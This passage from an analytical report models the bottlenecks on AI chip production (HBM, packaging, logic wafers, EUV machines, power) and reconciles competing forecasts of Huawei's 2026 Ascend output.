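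Sales of Cerebras hardware fell from $97 million to $69 million over the same year, but this is weak evidence of falling demand. The company increasingly rents out its machines instead of selling them, and its cloud revenue rose by 265%. It also subtracts the value of share warrants given to customers from its reported revenue. In the second quarter, hardware revenue fell from $70 million to $54 million with that deduction and rose to $82 million without it.

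Cerebras's orders suggest much stronger demand than its sales do. At the end of June, it had $25.4 billion of contracted work still to deliver, nearly 27 times the revenue it now expects for 2026. It was planning to raise manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during the year and had over 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. Because it avoids HBM, the company appears to be limited by manufacturing and data-centre capacity instead of memory.

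The demand may also be narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that two customers provided 86% of Cerebras's revenue. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, explain that Cerebras machines serve each user very fast, but that buyers long cared more about total throughput, where chips with HBM did better.

Cerebras machines can increase the use of HBM. In a joint system that AMD describes, AMD's Helios racks process the prompts (prefill) and Cerebras machines generate the answers. Helios GPUs use HBM, so each sale of the joint system adds to demand for it. Huawei instead assigns prefill to its chip without HBM, the 950PR. The two designs differ because the 950PR's memory is slower than HBM, while Cerebras's on-chip memory is faster.

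### One limiting nutrient or several

Ecologists have argued for decades about whether a single input limits growth. In *Resource Limitation in Plants* (1985), Arnold Bloom, Stuart Chapin and Harold Mooney compared a plant to a firm. A plant short of nitrogen can grow more roots, and one short of light can grow more leaves. A plant does best by adjusting its growth until the last unit invested in acquiring each resource yields the same extra growth. At that point every resource limits the plant equally, which ecologists call co-limitation.

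Fertiliser experiments give this view some support. In a 2007 meta-analysis, James Elser and colleagues found that adding nitrogen and phosphorus together raised growth far more than adding either one, on land, in lakes and in the sea. In 2011, Stanley Harpole and colleagues reviewed 641 experiments that added the two nutrients separately and together. More than half showed a combined response larger than expected from the separate responses. Only 28% met a strict definition of co-limitation, which requires growth to respond either to each nutrient alone or only to both together.

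The minimum rule can hold even when increasing two inputs together raises output by more than the sum of their separate gains. If the invented maker gets 20% more HBM, its output rises by 12%. If it gets 20% more packaging, output doesn't change. If it gets both, output rises by 20%, even though one input limits output at every stage. The rule also allows output to rise only when both inputs increase, if their ceilings are equal. If output rises when either input increases alone, that is harder to explain with one product and one recipe.

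Two inputs can limit total output at the same time when there are several products. Harpole and colleagues measured whole communities of plants, where nitrogen can limit one species and phosphorus another. Similarly, if Nvidia lacked memory while Broadcom lacked wafers, more of either input would raise world chip output.

Bloom, Chapin and Mooney's argument is a serious challenge to any claim that one input will remain the bottleneck for years. Chip companies shift their spending much as plants do. The hypothetical chipmaker spends $1.2 billion on logic and $2.88 billion on HBM each quarter, leaving some of the logic unused. If it divided the same $4.08 billion to match what each chip needs, it could make 1.011 million chips instead of 0.950 million, about 6% more. A sensible manager would rebalance spending this way every quarter, so no surplus would last.

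But the calculation assumes that the maker can buy the extra HBM at the old price. When the memory factories are full, spending more on HBM only raises its price, and the maker's best response is to buy less logic. Spending is then in balance, but memory still limits output. The supply of inputs comes back into balance only as fast as someone can build capacity for the scarce one.

Memory capacity is slow to expand. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes the new factories as several years from production. Kwon reports that SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, which is about 15% a year. By contrast, AsiaAI.FYI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity will nearly double between late 2025 and the end of 2026. Converting DRAM lines lets HBM output grow faster than total memory capacity. TrendForce forecasts that HBM supply, measured in bits,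 will rise 50% to 60% in 2027, but it expects demand to grow even faster.

Memory makers may not want to restore the balance quickly, either. IDC (2026) argues that they have learned from earlier cycles and are deliberately holding back capacity and letting prices reflect the shortage. They have reason to be cautious. SemiAnalysis reports that memory factories have run at about 95% of capacity in the strongest years and as little as 50% in the worst, and a factory ordered during a shortage may not open until there is a glut. Memory could therefore remain the bottleneck for several years and then be in surplus, with only a short period in between when all the inputs are equally scarce.

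## Projecting when the constraint will move

HBM will stay the limiting factor only as long as its ceiling is the lowest. To estimate how long that will last, the analyst projects every ceiling forward and finds the date when a different one becomes the lowest.

If two ceilings grow at steady annual rates, the number of years until they meet is

t = ln(C₂/C₁) ÷ ln((1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂))

C₁ is the lower ceiling today and g₁ is its growth rate, while C₂ and g₂ are the same quantities for the higher ceiling. Setting C₁(1 + g₁)^t equal to C₂(1 + g₂)^t and solving for t gives the formula. The ceilings meet only if the lower one grows faster.

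Suppose the invented maker's HBM ceiling grows by 60% a year from 0.950 million chips per quarter, and its packaging ceiling grows by 40% a year from 1.064 million. The two ceilings meet at 1.42 million chips per quarter after t = ln(1.12) ÷ ln(1.6/1.4) = 0.113 ÷ 0.134 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. After that, packaging is the limit, and output grows by 40% a year instead of 60%.

Small changes in the assumptions move this date a long way:

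| Change in assumptions | Months until packaging is the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| HBM grows by 70% a year | 7 |
| HBM grows by 50% a year | 20 |
| HBM grows by 45% a year | 39 |
| HBM ceiling is 5% higher today | 6 |
| HBM ceiling is 5% lower today | 15 |

Few analysts know a ceiling to within 5%, so a forecast of the month, or even the quarter, is too precise. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst can draw the growth rates at random along with the other variables, then report the chance that each input is the limit in each future quarter.

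The analyst also has to check every pair of inputs. If the maker's logic ceiling grows by only 20% a year from 1.197 million, the HBM ceiling overtakes it after 9.6 months, slightly before HBM would overtake packaging. Logic then becomes the limit and packaging never does, even though packaging had less slack at the start. If logic grows by 25% a year, packaging becomes the limit first, and logic replaces it about two months later.

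### When each chip's needs change

The growth rates in the formula are for ceilings, which depend on both supply and use per chip:

growth of ceiling = (1 + growth of supply) ÷ (1 + growth of use per chip) − 1

If the supply of HBM grows by 60% while the memory in each chip grows by 50%, the HBM ceiling rises by only 7%. The packaging ceiling, growing at 40%, would rise further above it, so HBM would remain the limit.

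Larger packages have the same effect on packaging. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to go from 5.5-reticle packages to 14-reticle ones by 2028, which would cut the maximum number of packages per wafer from 14 to 5. If TSMC doubled its capacity from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month while every customer moved to the larger size, its maximum output would fall from 1.8 million packages a month to 1.3 million. An analyst projecting this far ahead should therefore count computing power or memory bandwidth instead of packages.

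### Lead times

Factories open on particular dates, so assuming steady growth is a simplification. If all of the invented maker's extra HBM came from one plant that opened after 12 months, HBM would be the limit for the whole year, and packaging would become the limit as soon as the plant opened.

Lead times determine which capacity the analyst can treat as known. If a factory takes two years to build, any new factory that will produce chips next year is already under construction, so the analyst can list it. Output three years away depends on decisions companies haven't made yet.

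Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, gave lead times for factories and data centres in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The power figures come from Epoch AI's 2024 report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030.

| What a company wants to add | Typical lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging equipment | At least 7 to 9 months | Chen |
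| Data-centre building | 8 months to a year | Patel |
| Gas or solar power plant | Under 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Electrical transformer | Up to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Memory factory | 2 years | Patel |
| Logic factory | 2 to 3 years | Patel |
| Connecting a new US power plant to the grid | About 5 years | Epoch AI |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | Epoch AI |

Packaging has the shortest lead time of the three chip inputs, which helps explain why its shortage eased first. TSMC can still raise its packaging output for late 2027 by ordering equipment now, but a memory maker that starts building a new factory now will get no chips from it until around the end of 2028.

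Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. Patel said they began building again only three to six months after prices rose, so the new factories won't add much until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers have to fit more equipment into existing buildings or buy old ones, as Micron did in Taiwan. A memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so a factory that starts its first wafers in January 2028 would add to chip output from about June.

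### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Forecasts of packaging capacity have risen repeatedly. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported that capacity was expected to reach 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and in June 2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES expected 88,000. By July 2026 the bank Mizuho had raised its forecast for the year from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). If the recent estimate of 130,000 is right, the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were about 30% too low.

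Sources agree less about future capacity. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays supply-chain reports, treats the forecast of 200,000 for 2027 as a minimum and says optimists hope for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. Doubling from 130,000 to 260,000 would require growth of 100% a year if TSMC finished by the end of 2027, or 41% a year if it finished by the end of 2028.

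Other packaging companies are expanding too. In June 2026 TrendForce relayed an estimate that they would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and that the gap between packaging supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to expect a packaging bottleneck through at least 2028.

TrendForce forecasts that the supply of HBM, measured in bits, will grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. If TSMC's packaging capacity rises in a straight line from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it can process about 1.98 million wafers over the year, 65% more than in 2026. If capacity reaches 250,000 instead, the increase is 90%. In either case, packaging would grow faster than HBM, and HBM would remain the tighter of the two.

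But in the lower case, with 65% more wafers, the packaging ceiling would grow only slightly faster than HBM's. It would grow more slowly if larger packages cut the number of packages per wafer by more than 3% to 9%. In the higher case, the cut would have to exceed 16% to 21%. Putting less memory on each chip, as Nvidia is considering for Rubin Ultra, would also bring packaging closer to being the limit.

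Logic capacity is growing more slowly. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC raised its target for 3-nanometre capacity to 165,000 wafers a month. This is 24% to 29% above its estimated output in late 2025. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

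AI companies can make up for slow growth in wafer capacity by taking a larger share of the wafers. Chen reported in September that Amazon's chip unit had gained more 3-nanometre capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still had most of TSMC's advanced resources. The crossing formula works for a shared input if C₁ is the share that AI chips take now and C₂ is the largest share they could get. Suppose AI's need for 3-nanometre wafers grows by 55% a year, capacity grows by 25%, and other buyers keep 20% of the wafers. AI chips would reach the limit in about 26 months if they now take half the wafers, or in about 12 months if they take 65%.

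Patel goes further and says that almost no capacity is left to take from phones and PCs. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips used only about a tenth of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. The claim is more plausible for the 3-nanometre process alone, now that Rubin uses it.

HBM is therefore still the most likely limit in 2027, with 3-nanometre logic close behind. The limit in 2028 depends on when the new memory factories open. If they open on schedule, HBM could stop being the limit in the second half of the year, and logic would most likely replace it. TSMC's newer processes could ease the limit on logic, but only for companies that design chips for them. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects the combined capacity of its 2-nanometre process and that process's successor, A16, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would almost triple it.

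### Lithography machines

Makers of advanced logic and memory chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Patel predicts that these machines will become the main limit on AI chip output by 2028 or 2029.

The argument starts with the wafers needed to make enough Nvidia Rubin chips for a data centre whose servers draw a gigawatt. Patel's figures are 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers need about 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million passes.

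A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,000 passes a year. Dividing 2 million passes by this gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on how many passes each DRAM wafer needs. Even if each 5-nanometre wafer also needed 20 passes, DRAM would account for about 780,000 of the 2 million passes, or 4.6 per DRAM wafer. If DRAM needed only two passes per wafer, the total would fall to 1.56 million and each gigawatt would need 2.6 machines.

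Patel then estimates that chipmakers will have 700 machines in 2030. They already have 250 to 300, and ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. If annual shipments rise evenly to 100, the total in 2030 is 680 to 730. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines would be enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if chipmakers used every one for AI.

This overstates what the machines could do in 2030, because those delivered during the year would work for only part of it. ASML also disassembles each machine for shipping, and reassembling and testing it takes many months. Counting only machines delivered before 2030 gives about 170 gigawatts.

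ASML's plans already exceed Patel's production forecast. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 and then 110. ASML would then pass 100 in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected. In October, Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that the company was seeking ways to expand further.

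The faster expansion has a limited effect on chip output because output depends on all the machines in use, and new ones add to a large existing stock. Starting from 275 machines, Patel's forecast gives about 510 by the end of 2028 and ASML's plan gives 535. If ASML then kept making 110 a year, there would be 755 by the end of 2030, 7% more than in Patel's forecast.

Upgrading old machines can help more quickly. Making 340 machines 10% faster adds as much capacity as 34 new ones, about half of ASML's output in 2026. ASML says it is expanding its range of upgrades. Patel leaves speed improvements out of the calculation for simplicity, so the 200-gigawatt figure may be too low.

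The crossing formula gives a rough estimate of when EUV machines might become the limit. At the end of 2026 there will be about 340, enough for 97 gigawatts a year, and the stock will then grow by about 25% a year. Patel puts current additions of AI capacity at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. Suppose AI companies start at 25 gigawatts a year and can use half the machines. If AI chip output grows by 60% a year, it reaches the limit after 2.7 years, in late 2029. If it doubles every year, it reaches the limit in mid-2028. Patel's dates are therefore plausible, but only if HBM and logic factories allow such rapid growth.

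ASML's chief executive has said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand", and Xinhua reports that some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. This is evidence that machines are in short supply, but not that they limit chip output yet. Patel says clean-room space is the tighter limit in 2026 and 2027, because chipmakers have nowhere to put more machines.

A machine costs $300 million to $400 million, while a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. One machine supports about $14 billion of data-centre investment each year. Patel gives two reasons why ASML isn't expanding much faster despite this demand. First, the supply chain is highly specialised. Each machine needs about 18 precisely made mirrors, and the optics maker Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them. Second, suppliers don't believe the demand forecasts. Nvidia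 plans for somewhat less than AI companies ask for, and companies further up the chain plan for less still.

Lithography also complicates the minimum rule. A machine assigned to a logic factory isn't available to a memory factory, so when machines are scarce, the logic and memory ceilings depend on each other. By Patel's figures, logic needs about 60% of the passes and memory about 40%. An analyst who counted every machine toward both ceilings would overestimate each one.

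### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's August 2024 report shows how quickly projections like these can go out of date. Three of its four ceilings on a training run in 2030 depended on the supplies that Epoch AI expected by then:

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW for one run spread across the US |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e for training |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |

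Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips. The fourth ceiling, from delays within the computation, was at least 15 times higher than that run.

The power estimate compares demand with supply. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger than the run that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

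To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, which would give the run about 8 gigawatts. The 30 gigawatts for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 10% growth, AI would get about 11 gigawatts, and at 20% about 60.

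Several of the assumptions have turned out to be too low:

| Assumption in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Packaging capacity grows by 60% a year, implying 59,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | About 130,000 |
| HBM grows by 45% to 60% a year | Sales rose by about 90% in 2025 |
| TSMC can make 2.2 million 5- and 3-nanometre wafers a year, growing by 5% to 20% | About 3.4 million in 2025 |
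| AI data centres grow from 3 GW in 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 | Patel expected about 20 GW of new US capacity in 2026 alone |

The packaging assumption came from TSMC, as reported in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024). TSMC instead more than doubled its capacity each year on average. The HBM comparison is in dollars, so price changes may explain some of the difference. The two wafer estimates use different methods.

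Chip output also appears to be on track to match the report's conclusion. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100e. It estimated that one company might get a fifth of the world's production, so the world would have to make about 100 million. Nvidia alone is due to make 23 million H100e in 2026, and growth of 44% a year would raise that to 100 million in 2030.

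The power assumption was off by at least as much as the chip assumptions. Steady growth from 3 gigawatts to 30 would have put AI data centres at less than 10 gigawatts by the end of 2026, half of what Patel expected companies to add in that year alone. The report's ranking of power ahead of chips is therefore weak evidence about which will now be the limit.

### Power or chips in the United States

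Epoch AI and Patel disagree about what will limit AI in the United States, but neither thinks it will be the cost of power. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that paying for new gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030. Patel calculated that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

Estimates differ on how quickly companies can get more power. Epoch AI pointed to long waits for transmission lines and grid connections, and conservatively assumed that supply wouldn't grow faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. It acknowledged that power might be easier to expand than chip production if companies planned three to five years ahead.

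Patel thinks data centres can avoid much of the wait by generating power on site, and expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to be powered this way. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These options cost more, but they give a company short of power more alternatives than a company short of HBM, which has only three suppliers.

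Patel adds that the grid keeps about 20% of its capacity for a few hours of peak demand each year. If batteries and backup plants covered those peaks, data centres could use that capacity, about 200 gigawatts of a roughly 1,000-gigawatt grid, although the regulations would be difficult.

This argument is good for the next two or three years but weaker for 2030. Patel's lithography forecast allows for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, and over 70% of AI data centres are in the US. If that share held, the country would need power for 140 gigawatts of new servers a year, or about 175 with cooling and other losses. Freeing up 200 gigawatts of spare grid capacity would cover little more than one year of this demand. From 2000 to 2010, the US added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year, about a seventh of what it would need. If chip output grows as much as lithography allows, power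 could become the limit again.

Existing evidence doesn't settle whether chips or powered buildings are the limit. Patel reports that some AI companies have signed contracts to rent H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour, well above their cost. That shows a shortage of installed, running chips, but a lack of either chips or powered buildings could cause it. Evidence that finished chips are waiting in warehouses for power, or that powered buildings are standing empty, would help show which is scarce. Patel mentions data-centre delays at Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so power or construction is already the limit at some sites.

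A US power shortage would matter less for world chip output, because companies could send the chips to other countries. Patel lists Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India as places where data centres are growing much faster.

### Buildings, workers and money

Data-centre buildings go up faster than chip factories, but they need many workers. Dwarkesh Patel said in the interview that about 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel called labour a "humongous constraint" but expects companies to need less of it by assembling whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling, in Asian factories.

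Money could become the limit before lithography does. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion. Patel puts 2026 spending across the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion, including roughly $600 billion by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. The investment newsletter upcurious, in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, puts spending by the big cloud companies at $660 billion to $750 billion, up 67% on the year before. If total spending kept growing by 67% a year, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, enough for about 156 gigawatts. Cheaper chips would let the same money buy more capacity, but four more years of 67% growth is already a generous assumption.

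Whether investors would pay that much depends on what AI earns. Epoch AI noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so spending trillions could make sense if AI could do a large part of their work.

Funding can also limit one company while others have plenty of it. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion.

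## Re-running the model on new evidence: the case of Huawei

The projections for 2027 and 2028 rest on plans that companies and governments can change at short notice. When the plans change, the analyst has to run the model again and explain which piece of news changed the answer and by how much.

Huawei is a good test case because two research groups modelled its 2026 output at different times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, September 2025) concluded that domestic memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, five to six times as many.

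### Changing one item at a time

An analyst can deal with new evidence in five steps:

1. Keep a dated record of every input, with its unit, its source and any condition attached to it, such as "no smuggling".
2. When news arrives, decide whether it changes a parameter, a stock or the structure of the model.
3. Change one item, run the model, and write down the result before changing the next.
4. Report how much each change moved the result.
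5. Score the old forecast on the conditions its makers stated.

A parameter is a number that applies in every period, such as a yield. A stock is an amount the maker can use only once. The structure is the list of inputs, suppliers and chip designs in the model.

Confusing a stock with a parameter can cause large errors. Suppose a journalist discovers that the invented maker has 800,000 spare HBM stacks in a warehouse, enough for 95,000 extra chips. An analyst who entered them as a 10% rise in quarterly supply would add 95,000 chips every quarter and overestimate the year's output by 285,000.

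With the minimum rule, the effect of each change also depends on what the analyst has already changed. Suppose the maker gets 20% more HBM and 20% more packaging. If the analyst enters the HBM first, the HBM adds 114,000 chips and the packaging then adds 76,000. If the analyst enters the packaging first, it adds nothing and the HBM then adds all 190,000. Averaging the two orders credits 152,000 chips to HBM and 38,000 to packaging, and an analyst who uses only one order should say which one.

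### SemiAnalysis's model of September 2025

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Of the 2025 chips, 653,000 were the two-die 910C, and most of the rest were the older, single-die 910B. A dated record of their model would look something like this:

| Item | Value | Kind | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies from TSMC | 2.9 million | Stock | Runs out by about mid-2026 |
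| SMIC's advanced capacity | 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | Parameter | Conservative estimate |
| Foreign HBM | 13 million stacks | Stock | Runs out by the end of 2025 |
| New foreign HBM | None | Structure | No smuggling |
| Domestic HBM in 2026 | About 2 million stacks | Parameter | CXMT is the only supplier |
| Slower kinds of memory | None | Structure | Unsuitable for leading models |

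Huawei obtained the TSMC dies in violation of export controls. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million it shipped just before the US controls took effect. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips if no packages fail, or 1.3 million at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei.

The 2026 forecast uses the same division. At eight stacks per chip, two million domestic stacks are enough for 250,000 chips, the bottom of the published range. The top of the range, 300,000 chips, would need 2.4 million stacks. Both figures assume that no packages fail.

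Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. They expected SMIC to need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably meant per year, because 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.54 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked.

Making 5 million chips from that many wafers would require a die yield of about 68%, after allowing for packaging losses. At the 18% yield in the earlier example based on Huawei's phone chip, the same wafers would support only 1.3 million chips, which is still about five times as many as the domestic HBM could support. The 5 million figure is therefore doubtful, but HBM is the limiting factor at either yield.

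### Dies, stacks and chips

Comparing these figures with other estimates for 2026 requires checking the units. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an article for AI Frontiers, estimated that China could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield. The 7 million must be stacks, since 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 is 612,500. Seven million single memory dies, with eight to a stack, would support fewer than 80,000 chips.

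Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, published in September 2025, reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. The 910C and the Ascend 950 each have two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate.

The same report also gives a lower starting point than SemiAnalysis. According to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, Bloomberg's sources put 2025 production at no more than 1 million dies, while SemiAnalysis's chip counts for that year imply nearly 1.5 million.

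| Source | What the 2026 figure counts | Figure | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | CXMT's HBM stacks | 2 million | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula | China's HBM stacks | 7 million | 600,000, all designers |
| Bloomberg | Huawei's logic dies | Up to 1.6 million | Up to 800,000 |
| DIGITIMES | Chinese vendors' accelerators | 2.123 million | Over 1.06 million from Huawei |
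| Epoch AI | Huawei's accelerators | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* puts Huawei's share of Chinese vendors' shipments at more than half. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for Huawei would be 71% of that total. The two estimates are compatible, but DIGITIMES counts only "high-end" accelerators and may leave out some that Epoch AI includes.

JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the logic wafer to the finished chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Logic for the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore entered SMIC's factories between about May 2025 and April 2026. A new SMIC production line that opened in summer 2026 could not add to that year's total.

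### Epoch AI's four sources of memory

Epoch AI models each supply of memory separately and matches it to the chip that can use it:

| Memory | Chip | Number of chips | Share of chips | Share of arithmetic | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Stockpiled and earlier smuggled HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| Domestic HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 16% | 14% | 25% |
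| Newly smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The last two columns follow from each chip's specifications. Half the chips have no HBM, and that half provides less than a third of the memory bandwidth.

The 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, not from a limit calculated from the supply of memory. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is weaker support than it looks, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's reported plans.

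The stockpile estimate is a piece of accounting:

| Step | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 166.4 |
| Less 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each | −24.0 |
| Less 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each | −97.6 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 44.8 |

The two deductions cover production in late 2024 and 2025 and allow for an 80% packaging yield. At the same yield, the remaining 44.8 million gigabytes would make 280,000 910Cs. Like the unattributed supply in the world HBM estimates, this remainder is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, it could make only 150,000 more 910Cs, and if it got 90%, it could make 410,000 more.

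Smuggling in 2025 raises the estimate for 2026 from 280,000 chips to 430,000. Huawei could use smuggled HBM in its 2025 910Cs, which saved enough of its stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part. It treated revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converted it to gigabytes at $15 each, and assumed 80% went to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, since ordinary business could also explain a rise in revenue.

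For domestic HBM, Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's production. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated that CXMT had HBM capacity of 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expected this to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. They also estimated that 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%.

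Epoch AI treats these capacities as year-end rates and applies the five-month lag for memory wafers. Together, these adjustments cut the estimated number of chips that domestic HBM can support in 2026 from about 960,000 to 240,000. That reduction is larger than the number of chips all the foreign HBM would add.

Like its larger rivals, CXMT can earn more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, so it has a commercial reason to expand HBM slowly. Wang and colleagues note that the company's plans for the money raised in its stock-market listing include no HBM project. They expect the government to push it toward HBM anyway, so the forecast for 2028 depends partly on politics.

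### What accounts for the difference

SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks support 250,000 chips, so Epoch AI's total is 1.25 million higher. Each part of the gap corresponds to an entry in the dated record:

| Change | Kind | Effect on 2026 output (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without HBM | Structure | +750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left over from the stockpile | Stock | +280,000 |
| HBM saved by smuggling in 2025 | Stock | +150,000 |
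| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Structure | +80,000 |
| Domestic HBM | Parameters | −10,000 |
| Total | | +1,250,000 |

As long as there is enough logic for all the chips, the order of the changes doesn't matter, because each kind of memory goes into its own chips and the results are added together. At the low yields in the phone-chip example, 1.5 million Ascends in this mix would need about 11,000 SMIC wafers a month. That is less than a fifth of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026, so logic would not have been the limit even without the dies from TSMC.

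The small change in the domestic estimate hides larger ones that cancel out. The 910C has 128 GB of memory, while Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 GB. It gives Huawei only 75% of CXMT's HBM, because other Chinese designers want it too, and adds all the output of XMC, a smaller memory maker that it assumes produces a tenth as much as CXMT. If the stacks in SemiAnalysis's forecast hold 16 GB each, as the 910C requires, the steps between the two estimates are:

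| Change | Chips | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's forecast | 250,000 | |
| 96 GB per chip, not 128 | 333,000 | +83,000 |
| 80% packaging yield | 267,000 | −67,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's output, plus XMC's | 227,000 | −40,000 |
| CXMT makes 34 million GB, not 32 million | 240,000 | +13,000 |

Epoch AI's numbers imply 34 million gigabytes if it applies the 80% packaging yield here too. The two estimates of CXMT's output are then only 6% apart. But if SemiAnalysis assumed 24 GB stacks, its forecast was 48 million gigabytes and Epoch AI's is much lower. This possible gap would not show up in a comparison of chip counts alone.

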